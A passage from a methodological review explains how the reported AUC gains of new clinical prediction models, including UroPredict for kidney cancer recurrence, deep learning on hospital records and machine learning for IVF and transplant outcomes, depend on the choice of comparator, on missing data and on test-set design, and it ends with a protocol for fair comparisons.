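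The main ten-year analysis also used an unusual group of patients. Of Gabriel and colleagues' 17,659 patients, it kept only the 833 who had an event within ten years or records showing ten years without one, and 59% of them had events. This selection could help an imaging model in particular. The scans date from 2010 to 2023, so patients with ten event-free years must have been scanned early in that period, while patients with events could have been scanned later. A network might therefore learn to recognise differences between older and newer scans, which PREVENT does not use. When the researchers kept everyone and counted people without a recorded event as event-free, CARDINAL's advantage was smaller. They argue that the missing follow-up blurred a real signal, which is possible, but the data do not rule out that differences in scan age inflated the main result.

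The gain is also smaller against a stronger comparator. Gabriel and colleagues fitted a model to 70 conventional measurements of the shape of the heart and major vessels, and it reached an AUC of 0.826. CARDINAL's AUC was 0.040 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.249). Simpler measurements of the same scans therefore provided most of CARDINAL's 0.200 advantage over PREVENT, in the same patients and for the same outcome.

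Baseline strength can affect the AUC gain even within one study. *Sex-specific cardiovascular risk prediction* (2026) tested AI measurements of heart fat in 8,169 people, using the calcium score alone as the baseline. In women, adding heart fat raised the AUC from 0.671 to 0.691, and a model built specifically for women reached 0.714. In men, calcium alone reached 0.769, and adding heart fat did not change the AUC significantly. Part of this difference between the sexes would exist even if heart fat were equally informative in both, because by the formula above, an independent marker that adds 0.020 to a baseline of 0.671 would add only about 0.010 to one of 0.769.

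## One kidney cancer model against four older scores

UroPredict estimates the chance that kidney cancer will return after surgery. Doctors use such estimates to decide how often to scan a patient and whether to offer drug treatment after the operation. Margue, Ferrer and colleagues built the model and compared it with four older scores (*UroPredict*, 2024). Their study shows how much one model's AUC gain can vary with the comparator.

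UroPredict's developers used records of 3,372 patients who had surgery at 23 French hospitals between 2000 and 2020 for kidney cancer that had not spread to distant organs. Ten hospitals provided 2,241 patients for building the model, and the other 13 provided 1,131 for testing it. The developers tried random forests, boosted decision trees and a form of Cox regression that shrinks or drops weak predictors. The Cox regression did best, so UroPredict is a regression equation, although they describe it as machine learning. It has 24 predictors, of which tumour size, tumour type and age at surgery were the most important.

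The outcome was recurrence near the kidney, spread to other organs or death from any cause, whichever came first. Margue and colleagues measured the AUC at different times after surgery, and its average from six months to five years was 0.81 in the test patients.

### Gains from 0.02 to 0.17

All four older scores rely mainly on what a pathologist finds in the removed tumour, such as its stage, size and grade (how abnormal the cells look). GRANT also uses age, and UISS uses performance status, a rating of how well the patient copes with daily life. The table shows how each score compared with UroPredict.

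| Comparator | Test patients with a score | AUC of the score | AUC of UroPredict | AUC gain | One-sided P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRANT | 1,008 (89%) | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.17 | below 0.01 |
| UISS | 882 (78%) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.12 | below 0.01 |
| SSIGN | 946 (84%) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Leibovich 2018 | 578 (51%) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

UroPredict's AUC gain over GRANT is 0.15 larger than its gain over Leibovich 2018. Of that difference, 0.11 arises because GRANT had a lower AUC than Leibovich 2018. The other 0.04 arises because UroPredict had a lower AUC among patients with a Leibovich score than among those with a GRANT score.

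The comparison with Leibovich 2018 does not establish that UroPredict is better, although the abstract describes it as outperforming traditional scores. The P value of 0.17 is one-sided, meaning it tests only whether the new model is better, and corresponds to roughly 0.34 on the more common two-sided test. The result also does not show that the two are equally good, because with only 578 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the Leibovich AUC ran from 0.67 to 0.83. *Article Spotlight* (2024), published by SOPHiA GENETICS, which helped to develop the model, claims more cautiously that UroPredict outperformed "most" of the usual scores.

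UroPredict's gain over GRANT and UISS may come partly from dividing patients more finely. Margue and colleagues describe GRANT as sorting patients into two risk groups and UISS into three. Patients in the same group tie, and AUC counts a tied pair as half correct. When the researchers sorted UroPredict's predictions into four groups, its AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.79.

The most relevant gain depends on which scores doctors use. NICE's *Kidney cancer* (2026), the national guideline for England, suggests six tools for predicting recurrence of clear cell cancer, the most common type. They include SSIGN and UISS but not GRANT or Leibovich 2018, so the largest gain in the table is over a score the guideline doesn't suggest. NICE's *Evidence review for risk prediction tools* (2025), a draft prepared for the guideline, rated GRANT poor at predicting recurrence and found no tool superior across all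 outcomes. It also noted that British doctors commonly use the 2003 version of the Leibovich score, which Margue and colleagues did not test. The guideline appeared two years after their study, but the gains over SSIGN and UISS are the most relevant to an English hospital today.

No independent test of UroPredict seems to have appeared since 2024. Margue and colleagues asked for validation in other populations, and SOPHiA GENETICS's *Try UroPredict* page offers the calculators for research use only. Researchers have continued to test the older scores. In *External Validation of Prognostic Models for Nonmetastatic Clear Cell Renal Cell Carcinoma*, Nakano, Miyamoto and colleagues (2026) tested Leibovich, SSIGN, GRANT and a set of American risk groups in 1,677 Japanese patients, but not UroPredict.

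Testing the model in a new country would be harder than the French test. The French test hospitals belonged to the same research network as the development hospitals, and the researchers divided the hospitals so that survival was similar in both groups. The older scores have already been tested under harder conditions. Margue and colleagues note that SSIGN's C-index was 0.84 in the patients used to build it and between 0.63 and 0.78 in later studies.

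### Patients without a score

UroPredict gave a prediction for all 1,131 test patients because the researchers imputed missing predictors, filling each gap with estimates based on the patient's other data. They did not do this for the older scores, so patients missing any component of UISS had no UISS and were left out of that comparison. Performance status was missing for 22% of the test patients, and the same share had no UISS.

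Each row of the table therefore describes a different group of patients. Both AUCs in a row come from the same patients, so the gain is a fair comparison, but AUCs in different rows are not directly comparable. SSIGN has a higher AUC than Leibovich 2018, but it may not be the better score, because many patients had only one of the two scores.

A complete-case comparison uses only patients with every component of the old score. This favours the old score, which is always calculated from full information, while some of the new model's inputs are estimates. In the UroPredict test set, 46% of patients lacked the ratio of two types of white blood cell that the model uses. But patients with complete records may be unusual. For example, hospitals may record more detail for larger tumours or for patients who join trials. The result therefore applies only to patients with complete records.

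Differences in the Brier score suggest that the groups differed. Margue and colleagues report this score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome, for which lower is better. At five years UroPredict scored 0.18 in all test patients but 0.13 in those with a GRANT score. The 123 patients without a GRANT score can hardly explain the whole gap, because their average would have to be about 0.59, far worse than the 0.25 that comes from giving everyone a risk of 50%. The adjustment for patients with short follow-up probably also contributed.

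Researchers could instead limit all the comparisons to patients who have all four scores. The gains would then be comparable with each other, but at most 578 patients would remain, and they would be more strictly selected.

Researchers could also impute the older scores' missing components in the same way as the new model's. The comparison would then include all 1,131 patients and show which tool predicts better from the same incomplete records. The older scores might do worse than in the complete cases, because estimated components are less accurate than recorded ones, but UroPredict might also do worse in the added patients. The imputation should use only what doctors would know when making the prediction. If a later recurrence is used to fill in a missing tumour grade, the imputed grade will contain information about the outcome and the AUC will be too high.

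Margue and colleagues also count availability as an advantage, because UroPredict worked for twice as many patients as Leibovich 2018. That can be a benefit, but including it in the AUC makes the gain much larger. Suppose everyone without a Leibovich score is assigned the same average risk. If missing scores are unrelated to the outcome and scores have the bell-shaped distributions described for the Framingham markers, the Leibovich AUC over all patients falls from 0.76 to about 0.66. UroPredict's AUC in all patients was 0.81, so its gain would be 0.15 instead of 0.02, even though both tools would rank patients with complete data exactly as before.

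That calculation is unfair to the older score, since a doctor without a Leibovich score still knows the tumour's size and stage. Gaps in a research database also don't show that doctors can't get the information. Under the 2026 guideline, pathologists should report what the chosen score needs, and in the draft review, the data for the recommended tools were expected to be available in practice. The model's availability also comes from imputing missing data, which would work for UISS too. Availability is best reported separately, as the share of patients in ordinary care who get a prediction from each tool.

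### A different outcome, population or time horizon

An older score used unchanged can also be at a disadvantage because it was built for another purpose. According to NICE, SSIGN was built to predict death from kidney cancer in patients with clear cell tumours, and UISS to predict death from any cause. GRANT covered both survival and recurrence, and Leibovich 2018 covered progression and death from kidney cancer, with separate equations for three tumour types. UroPredict's developers fitted it to the same outcome they used to compare the tools.

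Deaths from any cause made up 88 of the 480 events in the whole French group. UroPredict includes age, performance status and a rating of fitness for surgery, all of which help to predict deaths unrelated to the tumour. SSIGN includes only tumour features, so it can't be expected to identify someone likely to die of heart disease. It was also used on the 26% of test patients whose tumours were not clear cell. Even so, it came within 0.03 of UroPredict, so testing an older score on an outcome and population it wasn't designed for does not always give the new model a large gain.

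The guideline recommends these tools for estimating recurrence within five years, but the comparison uses AUCs averaged from six months to five years. UroPredict's AUC was 0.86 at one year and 0.71 at five years, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.80 for the five-year figure. Half the patients had less than about 30 months of follow-up, so the five-year figure is based on few patients. Margue and colleagues do not report the older scores' AUCs at five years, so it is unclear whether UroPredict ranks patients better over the period that doctors plan for.

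In *Comparisons of established risk prediction models for cardiovascular disease*, Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues (2012) reviewed 20 articles that compared at least two of eight established heart-risk models in the same people. The higher AUC exceeded the lower by more than 5% in relative terms (for example, 0.74 against 0.70) in only 10 of the 56 comparisons. By that standard, UroPredict clearly outperformed GRANT and UISS but not SSIGN or Leibovich 2018.

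In 32 of the 56 comparisons, only one of the two models had been developed to predict the outcome being tested. That model had the higher AUC in 25 of the 32 (78%). Such a comparison can be fair, because a hospital that wants to predict that outcome should prefer a model designed for it. But a researcher who chooses the outcome can influence which model has the higher AUC, and the result is weak evidence about which set of predictors is better.

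Siontis and colleagues also found that some studies handled missing data crudely. In eight comparisons, researchers assumed that people with no information on smoking were non-smokers. The more a model relies on smoking, the more this assumption weakens it.

### Authors who test their own models

Margue and colleagues were testing their own model. In the heart-risk literature, Siontis and colleagues found that authors always reported a higher AUC for models they had developed, both in all five articles that introduced a model and in all three later articles by people who had helped to develop one. Of seven later articles by independent authors, two reported a higher AUC for the older model.

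This pattern does not prove that the authors were biased. If authorship made no difference, both exceptions would fall among the seven independent articles by chance about one time in five. New models may also be better, and researchers have little reason to publish one that isn't. This selection causes bias because the published comparisons include the lucky results and leave out the unlucky ones. Developers also know their own model well and may handle its inputs more carefully than a rival's. Siontis and colleagues found formal tests of the AUC difference for only two of the 56 comparisons, so readers usually could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

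### When a score changes the outcome it predicts

A score already in use can look less accurate because staff act on it and prevent some of the outcomes it predicts. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) uses hospital readmission as an example. Some hospitals calculate the LACE index, a score of readmission risk, and give extra help, such as a follow-up phone call, to patients who score above 10. If the help works, some of these patients avoid readmission, and the index then appears to have been wrong about them.

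This can create an AUC gain, as in a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 160 of whom would be readmitted without help. The existing score flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 160. A new model also flags 200, including 80 of the 160, so both tools have an AUC of 0.68. The two flag 100 patients in common, 60 of whom would be readmitted without help. The hospital then phones everyone the existing score flags, and the calls prevent half of their readmissions.

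| Patients in the analysis | AUC of the score in use | AUC of the new model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, if nobody received help | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| All, after the phone calls | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Only those who received no call | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.07 |

The old score loses more because the people it flags are the ones who get the calls. Leaving those people out is worse, because everyone who remains has the same result on the old score. Chen and colleagues call the first problem outcome bias and the second selection bias.

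They also work out the size of the distortion in a randomised trial of the intervention, when researchers average the AUCs from the treated and untreated groups in proportion to their planned sizes:

estimated AUC − true AUC = *βσ* − *α*(true AUC − 0.5)

The true AUC is the AUC the model would have if nobody received the intervention. *σ* is the covariance between patients' ranks under the model and the intervention's effect on their risk. It is negative when the intervention lowers risk most in the patients the model ranks highest. The other two terms, *α* and *β*, depend on the share of patients treated and on how common the outcome is with and without treatment, so they are the same for every model in the trial. The worse model can appear better only if its *σ* is higher than the better model's and its apparent lead in AUC is smaller than *β* times the difference between the two *σ* values.

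Statisticians can sometimes correct such bias by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. That requires some chance in who gets treated, which a fixed cut-off removes because everyone above 10 gets the intervention. A hospital could pause the intervention, but it might then have to find other work for the team that provides it. Chen and colleagues prefer a randomised trial, whose untreated group gives an unbiased AUC for both models. They also propose a way to reweight the treated group so that its data can be used too.

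Drug treatment probably caused little of this bias in the UroPredict study, because the patients had surgery by January 2020, before any trial had shown that immunotherapy after surgery delays recurrence. Future comparisons will be harder because NICE now recommends one such drug, pembrolizumab, as an option for patients at increased risk. A score that helps to select these patients may therefore appear to overestimate their risk.

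Scans could have the opposite effect. The English guideline suggests eight scans in five years for high-risk patients and three for low-risk patients, who have their first after a year. Doctors will therefore tend to find recurrences earlier in people with high scores, which could make the score that set the schedule look better at predicting early recurrence.

### When to use a published score unchanged

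Despite these handicaps, the unchanged score is the right comparator for a model meant to replace it, because doctors use the score unchanged. They read the SSIGN score from a pathology report and act on it, with the weights its developers chose in 2002. If those weights are outdated or the score was meant for another outcome, patients bear the consequences, and updating the score before the comparison would hide those consequences. Researchers making this comparison should choose the version in local use, test it on the outcome that guides the decision, and apply it as doctors do, including any risk groups.

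The older scores need recalibrating when a study compares predicted risks as well as rankings. UroPredict had a better five-year Brier score than GRANT in the same patients, 0.13 against 0.20. Some of that difference may arise because GRANT's overall level of risk no longer fits French patients, which a hospital could correct without buying a new model. SSIGN had no Brier score to compare because it gives risks only for death from kidney cancer. Recalibration is also needed to support claims of clinical usefulness. Margue and colleagues show that using UroPredict would be better than treating all patients alike, but they do not compare it in this way with the older scores, either unchanged or recalibrated.

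To show that machine learning or extra predictors caused the gain, Margue and colleagues would also have needed to compare their model with a refitted score. They could have estimated new weights for SSIGN's predictors in their 2,241 development patients and tested the refitted version alongside the original.

In a more recent Danish study, *DaRenCa risk score* (2026), researchers fitted a machine-learning model and two new Cox regressions for comparison, all to data from the same 2,782 patients with clear cell cancer. The machine-learning model's C-index was 0.022 higher (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.038) than that of the better regression, which used pathology results. However, the researchers imputed missing values for the regressions, while the machine-learning method handled them directly.

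## Machine learning against logistic regression on the same data

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as death in hospital, from a weighted sum of predictors. If *p* is the probability of the outcome and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the predictors, it assumes that

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Fitting a logistic regression means finding the weights *b* that make the observed outcomes most likely. In its simplest form, the model assumes that each extra year of age multiplies the odds of the outcome by the same amount, whatever the patient's age or other illnesses. Analysts can relax this assumption by adding curves and interactions (terms that let the effect of one predictor depend on another), but they have to choose which ones. Random forests, neural networks and boosted trees (many small decision trees added together, each fitted to the errors of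 the earlier ones) can find curves and interactions that nobody specified. Comparing these methods with logistic regression is therefore the natural way to test whether their flexibility is useful. If both methods use the same predictors and patients, a higher AUC for the flexible one means either that it found a real pattern the regression missed or that the difference arose by chance.

### Two comparators in Google's hospital study

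*Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018) is an early and much-cited comparison, based on 216,221 hospital stays at two American university hospitals. Most earlier models used a short list of variables that researchers had selected and cleaned by hand. Rajkomar and colleagues used the whole record, including doctors' notes. By discharge, the record for an average stay held more than 200,000 items. They trained two kinds of neural network and a set of boosted decision rules, and tested them on 21,751 held-back stays. For comparison, they built three models on the same data that used short lists of variables, each based on a published score.

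| Outcome | Deep learning AUC at the two hospitals | Short model AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, predicted after 24 hours | 0.95 and 0.93 | 0.85 and 0.86 | 0.10 and 0.07 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days, predicted at discharge | 0.77 and 0.76 | 0.70 and 0.68 | 0.07 and 0.08 |
| Stay of seven days or more, predicted after 24 hours | 0.86 and 0.85 | 0.76 and 0.74 | 0.10 and 0.11 |

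The study's supplement includes a fuller logistic regression, and Vollmer and colleagues put deep learning's AUC lead over logistic regression in this study at only 0.01 to 0.02. Most of the gain in the table therefore comes from the short models' limited inputs, and regression could use the extra information too.

The short model for deaths was a logistic regression with 28 predictors, so readers can't judge how strong the baseline was from the name of the method. Google Research's *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records*, which announced the results, compares an AUC of 0.86 for long stays with 0.76 for "traditional logistic regression". Readers could easily attribute the 0.10 difference to using neural networks instead of regression.

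Rajkomar and colleagues also describe a woman with advanced breast cancer who died ten days after admission. Deep learning had put her risk of death at 19.9%, compared with 9.3% from the short model. The networks gave weight to notes about infected fluid around her lungs and to a nurse's record of her risk of pressure sores, while the short model relied mainly on blood tests and her pulse. This is only one case, but it illustrates how the effect of using different data can be mistaken for the effect of using a different algorithm.

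Even so, deep learning can be worth using without a large gain. Rajkomar and colleagues say the main novelty was that nobody had to choose the variables by hand, and they cite a common estimate that preparing the data takes 80% of the effort in such projects. A hospital might accept a tiny gain, or none, in return for less preparation, but it would have to weigh that against the cost of the networks, which needed a lot of computing and specialist staff.

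### Reviews of many comparisons

In a 2019 review of comparisons from across medicine, Christodoulou and colleagues concluded that machine learning predicted no better than logistic regression. They grouped the comparisons by risk of bias, which is the likelihood that flaws in a study's design or analysis distorted its result. According to Shahzad, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data*, machine learning was ahead by 0.34 in the review's comparisons at high risk of bias and by 0.00 in those at low risk.

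Those differences are in the logit of the AUC, which is log(AUC / (1 − AUC)). An increase of 0.34 in the logit raises an AUC from 0.75 to 0.81, or from 0.90 to 0.93. The difference between the two groups of comparisons suggests that much of machine learning's apparent advantage came from poor methods, but the groups may also have differed in size or subject.

Shahzad and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used machine learning to predict whether IVF would lead to a live birth, based on clinical and laboratory records instead of embryo images. Twenty reported AUCs for both logistic regression and machine learning on the same data. In these studies, the median gain in AUC from logistic regression to the best machine learning model was 0.028 (range −0.020 to +0.177), and in ten of them the gain was no more than 0.025. Pooling the 16 studies that allowed it gave a larger gain of about 0.056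 (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.090) over a logistic regression AUC of 0.75. A few very large gains can raise a pooled estimate, which is a kind of average, but their size doesn't affect the median.

The largest gap in AUC, 0.901 against 0.724, comes from a study of 3,012 patients that described no separate test data. These figures are therefore apparent performance, which favours the model that can fit more noise. The gap was much smaller when Shao and colleagues tested their model on 613 couples treated in a later period. Its AUC was 0.69, against 0.68 for an established regression that they had refitted to their own data. Theirs was the only one of the 48 studies that Shahzad and colleagues rated at low risk of bias.

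Thirteen of the 16 pooled studies were at high risk of bias. Their pooled AUC gain of 0.055 was no larger than the 0.059 in the other three, but the confidence interval for those three was wide (−0.030 to 0.125), so we can't tell from the IVF studies alone whether bias explains the gain. On the logit scale, the overall gain was 0.33, almost the same as the 0.34 that Christodoulou and colleagues found in comparisons at high risk of bias.

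Gogna, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival*, found 28 comparisons of machine learning and regression in the same kidney transplant patients. The models predicted either the survival of the transplanted kidney or whether it would be slow to start working. The median difference was 0.01 in favour of machine learning, and the middle half of the differences lay between −0.02 and 0.03. Machine learning was ahead by more than 0.02 in 11 comparisons and regression in 7.

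Flexible methods seem to perform worse in small samples, but in transplant data they have not clearly outperformed regression even in very large ones. In the nine cohorts with fewer than 1,000 recipients, the median difference in AUC (machine learning minus the comparison model) was −0.03, and individual results ranged from −0.15 to +0.20. In the ten cohorts with 10,000 or more, the median was 0.01. In two of those ten, the comparison was a published model applied unchanged, and the gains were 0.070 and 0.030. In the other eight, it was a regression fitted to the study's own data. Seven of those differences were 0.01 or less, and the eighth was 0.033. The largest cohort, with 228,855 recipients, gave a difference of −0.001. Perhaps the variables in transplant records are close to additive in their effects, so there are few interactions to find.

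All five AUC gaps of 0.09 or more in favour of machine learning come from cohorts of about 3,000 recipients or fewer, and none was tested externally. Gogna and colleagues don't conclude that regression performs as well as machine learning, because the comparisons differed too much in outcomes, predictors and tuning, and few researchers reported the uncertainty in the performance difference. They rated 208 of the 212 reports on adults or mixed ages at high risk of bias.

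*Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Van de Putte and Speeckaert, 2026) likewise found that machine learning on clinical data did not consistently outperform the established equations for estimating kidney function. In one comparison, 58.9% of estimates from an ensemble (several models combined) were within 30% of patients' measured kidney function, compared with 74.1% of estimates from the standard formula.

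### Images, free text and newer networks

Machine learning has a clearer advantage when the input is an image, which a regression can't use in raw form. In a study that Van de Putte and Speeckaert describe, Tian and colleagues trained a neural network on 4,365 ultrasound images of kidneys. It detected chronic kidney disease with an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.869 for senior physicians. For the earliest stage, the AUCs were 0.781 for the network and 0.506 for the physicians, who did hardly better than chance. The network's lead is substantial, but the study compared it with doctors reading scans, so the result doesn't show how much it would add to a patient's routine blood and urine tests.

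Qin and colleagues made a comparison closer to that one. Their network estimated kidney scarring from several kinds of ultrasound and had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for a clinical model using kidney function and urine protein levels. The difference was not statistically significant.

In the IVF review, the AUC of one model rose from 0.65 with clinical data to 0.76 when its developers added a network that read time-lapse images of the embryo. The test set had only about 53 transfers, and the gain combines the effects of new data and a new method. A regression can also use images once software has turned them into numbers. Chang and colleagues used a logistic regression to combine ultrasound images with other patient measurements and reached an AUC of 0.96.

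Free text did not show a comparable advantage in the Google study, where the networks had access to the notes but their AUCs were only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than those of logistic regression. Networks trained in advance on many other tables of data may improve more on logistic regression, but there is little evidence yet. Shahzad and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study that had tested one on live births. In their own preprint, one such network, TabPFN, had an AUC of 0.650, against 0.667 for logistic regression, but the test set contained only 38 births, far too few to rank the two.

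### Straight lines, fewer predictors and unequal tuning

A regression can perform worse than a machine learning model because its developers didn't let it fit the shape of the relationship between a predictor and risk. Suppose three equal-sized groups of patients have low, normal and high values on a blood test, and 20%, 5% and 20% of them die, respectively. A regression that allows only a straight line will fit a flat one, give everyone the same risk and have an AUC of 0.50. A decision tree will separate the normal values from the rest and have an AUC of 0.63, but so will a regression with a curve or a separate weight for each group. The tree does rank patients better than the first regression, but its AUC gain of 0.13 isn't evidence that machine learning is needed.

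Giving the two methods different predictors causes a similar problem, as the short models in the Google study show. In the kidney transplant review, both methods had the same predictors in only 22 of the 28 comparisons. Even with the same predictors, a comparison may not be useful. In one IVF study, boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.895 and logistic regression 0.893, but both used predictors that doctors would know only after the treatment had ended, so neither model could have helped a couple make a decision.

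Tuning means searching for good settings, such as the number of trees and how many branches each may have. Regression also has settings, including how strongly to shrink the weights towards zero, which protects against overfitting, and how many bends to allow in a curve. Shahzad and colleagues found studies in which researchers reported tuning only the model they were proposing. If researchers try 200 settings for the boosted trees but use the software's defaults for the regression, part of the gain comes from the extra tuning.

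### Rebalanced and tiny test sets

When an outcome is rare, some researchers rebalance the data by removing patients without the outcome, copying patients with it, or creating synthetic patients that resemble them. Removing patients at random from a test set shouldn't change the AUC on average, though it makes the estimate less precise.

Copying is more harmful if researchers do it before splitting the data. Suppose they turn each patient with the outcome into five identical records, then randomly assign 80% of all records to the development set. A copy that lands in the test set has a 99.8% chance of having at least one duplicate in the development set. Deep decision trees can more or less memorise individual patients, so they will give that copy a high risk, whereas a regression with a dozen weights can't memorise anyone. The flexible model's advantage is therefore larger in the test set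 than it would be in new patients. Synthetic patients cause a milder form of the same problem, since each is a blend of real ones.

Shahzad and colleagues list several studies that rebalanced the data before splitting them, and one that tested its model on a mixture of real and synthetic records and reported an AUC of 0.927. They add that rebalancing worsens calibration. A model trained on data in which half the patients have the outcome will overestimate risk wherever the outcome is less common, unless its predictions are corrected.

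Small test sets mostly add noise to the comparison. One IVF study tested its models on 37 treatment cycles and found an AUC of 0.72 for the best machine learning model and 0.69 for logistic regression. If about 15 of those cycles ended in a birth, each AUC would have a standard error of roughly 0.09. The 0.03 difference would mean that the machine learning model correctly ranked about ten more of the 330 possible pairs of one cycle that ended in a birth and one that did not.

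### Picking the best of several models

Random noise alone should put regression ahead as often as machine learning. But it favours machine learning when researchers test several machine learning models, report the best and compare it with a single regression.

Suppose that five machine learning models and a logistic regression are all equally good, and that each measured AUC equals the true one plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.01. The largest of five such errors is on average 1.163 standard errors above zero, so the best of the five machine learning models will look about 0.012 better than it is, on average. The regression's error averages zero, so comparing the two will show an average gain of about 0.012 that doesn't exist. The best of the five will beat the regression five times out of six, because each of the six models is equally likely to come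 first.

In practice the errors are not independent, since all the models face the same test patients. If those patients happen to be easy to rank, every AUC goes up together. When the correlation between any two models' errors is *ρ*, the expected excess becomes

1.163 × standard error × √(1 − *ρ*)

because the shared part of the error lifts the regression as well and cancels out of the gain. The table applies this to models with a true AUC of 0.75 in test sets where 40% of patients have the outcome, roughly the rate in many IVF studies. The standard errors come from the formula that Shahzad and colleagues used for studies that reported none.

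| Patients in the test set | Standard error of one AUC | False gain, independent errors | False gain, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.052 | 0.060 | 0.027 |
| 500 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| 2,600 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

A standard error of 0.01 therefore requires about 2,600 test patients, more than most of the IVF studies had. Shahzad and colleagues took the best machine learning model from each study, so with a few hundred test patients, selection alone could account for a good part of the median gain of 0.028. Gogna and colleagues avoided this by averaging over the different kinds of machine learning. When they instead took the best kind in each report, machine learning's advantage rose by 0.03 on average. Some of that rise may be real, since one kind of model may suit a dataset better than another, but the test results don't show how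 much.

Choosing the best model is fine if the choice and the final test use different patients. Five of the IVF studies reused their test or validation data to select a model. In one, the researchers tried three ways of dividing the data into development and test sets and kept the best.

### A one-line rule for psoriasis

*Longitudinal DLQI trajectory patterns and early risk updating in telepharmacy-monitored psoriasis* (Mercadal-Orfila, Salvador-Pareja and colleagues, 2026) starts with a much simpler comparator than most studies do. In it, 168 people with psoriasis filled in the DLQI, a questionnaire about how their skin disease affects their lives, which is scored from 0 to 30, with higher scores being worse. The researchers tried to predict whose score would fall by at least 4 points in six months, which happened in 70 people.

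Someone who starts below 4 can't fall by 4 points, so the first comparator was a rule that predicts improvement for everyone with a starting score of 4 or more. The researchers then added increasingly complex models and tested all of them on the same 100 random splits of the data, without tuning any.

| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| One-line rule: starting score of 4 or more | 0.791 |
| Logistic regression on the starting score alone | 0.923 |
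| Logistic regression on the starting score and 15 other facts | 0.823 |
| Random forest, same 16 predictors | 0.885 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), same 16 predictors | 0.900 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), same 16 predictors | 0.903 |

If Mercadal-Orfila and colleagues had followed the usual advice and compared the best flexible model with a regression on the same predictors, they would have reported an AUC gain of 0.080 for XGBoost. But XGBoost's AUC was 0.020 lower than that of a regression with a single predictor. The larger regression probably did badly because it had to estimate weights for predictors such as marital status and caffeine use from about 56 people who improved in each development set. XGBoost was less affected by the useless predictors, which is an advantage, but leaving them out worked at least as well.

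The rule and the one-predictor regression use the same information, but the rule's AUC is 0.132 lower because it divides people into only two groups and ranks everyone within a group equally. Much of the regression's high AUC also comes from the way the outcome is defined. Among people with a starting score of 4 or more, its AUC fell to 0.806. A model with all the other predictors but no starting score had an AUC of only 0.577.

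Using a later score improved prediction more than using a random forest. For predicting who would have a score of 0 or 1 after six months, regression had an AUC of 0.641 with the starting score and 0.753 with the score one month into follow-up. A random forest that used the early scores and background facts reached only 0.682. The study is small and has no external test, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

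### A fair protocol

Gogna and colleagues describe a fair test as one in which both methods have the same predictors, outcome and time horizon, receive equal care in tuning, and then face an independent group of patients. Shahzad and colleagues add requirements for handling the data. Together with the calculations above, their advice leads to a protocol along these lines:

1. Fix the moment of prediction, and allow only predictors that doctors would know by then.
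2. Start with the simplest comparators, such as a one-line rule and the strongest single predictor.
3. Build the regression properly, with curves for continuous predictors, any interactions that doctors have reason to expect, and shrinkage if patients are few.
4. Give every method the same predictors and the same tuning budget, for example 100 trials each.
5. Keep all the patients' records on one side of any split, and repeat every step, including imputation, rebalancing and the selection of predictors, within the development data only.
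6. Choose one machine learning model by cross-validation in the development data before looking at any test result.
7. Test that model and the regression once, on untouched patients from another hospital or a later period. Shahzad and colleagues recommend at least 100 patients with the outcome and preferably 200, though a difference of 0.01 needs far more.
8. Report the difference in AUC with a confidence interval, for instance by resampling the test patients and recalculating both AUCs each time, along with the calibration of both models.

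External testing matters because a model's advantage over logistic regression at the hospital where it was developed may not hold elsewhere. Sun and colleagues' pretreatment boosted-tree model for predicting live birth had an AUC of 0.88 in a random test set from their own hospital and 0.69 in 1,475 women at a second hospital.

Guo and colleagues followed much of this protocol in 8,389 IVF cycles. They gave ten methods the same tuning budget, and combining methods raised the AUC by at most 0.006 over the best single method. Adding information from later stages of treatment raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.731, and the AUC was 0.719 in 2,058 cycles at a second hospital.

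## AI reading of mammograms against questionnaire-based breast cancer risk models

Breast cancer risk models estimate a woman's chance of developing the disease, usually over the next five or ten years. Doctors use them to decide who should have extra scans, genetic counselling or preventive drugs. These models get most of their information from a questionnaire or the medical record, so an AI model that reads the mammogram (the breast X-ray used in screening) has data that they mostly lack.

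Three clinical models are in common use:

- The Gail model uses age, race, age at first period, age at first birth, previous breast biopsies and the number of first-degree relatives (mother, sisters and daughters) with breast cancer.
- The BCSC model, named after the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, uses age, ethnicity, breast cancer in first-degree relatives, previous benign biopsies and breast density, which is how much of the breast is glandular and fibrous tissue instead of fat.
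- The Tyrer-Cuzick model takes a fuller family history, including more distant relatives, and adds hormonal factors, body mass index and the chance of carrying a high-risk gene. Newer versions can include density.

*Comparison of Mammography AI Algorithms with a Clinical Risk Model* (Arasu, Habel and Achacoso, 2023) gives AUCs of 0.62 to 0.66 for questionnaire-based breast cancer risk models. The same independent marker adds more to a weak baseline like this than to a strong one. By the derivation given for the Framingham score, a marker that adds 0.02 to an AUC of 0.80 would add about 0.05 to an AUC of 0.65.

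### Five algorithms and the BCSC model

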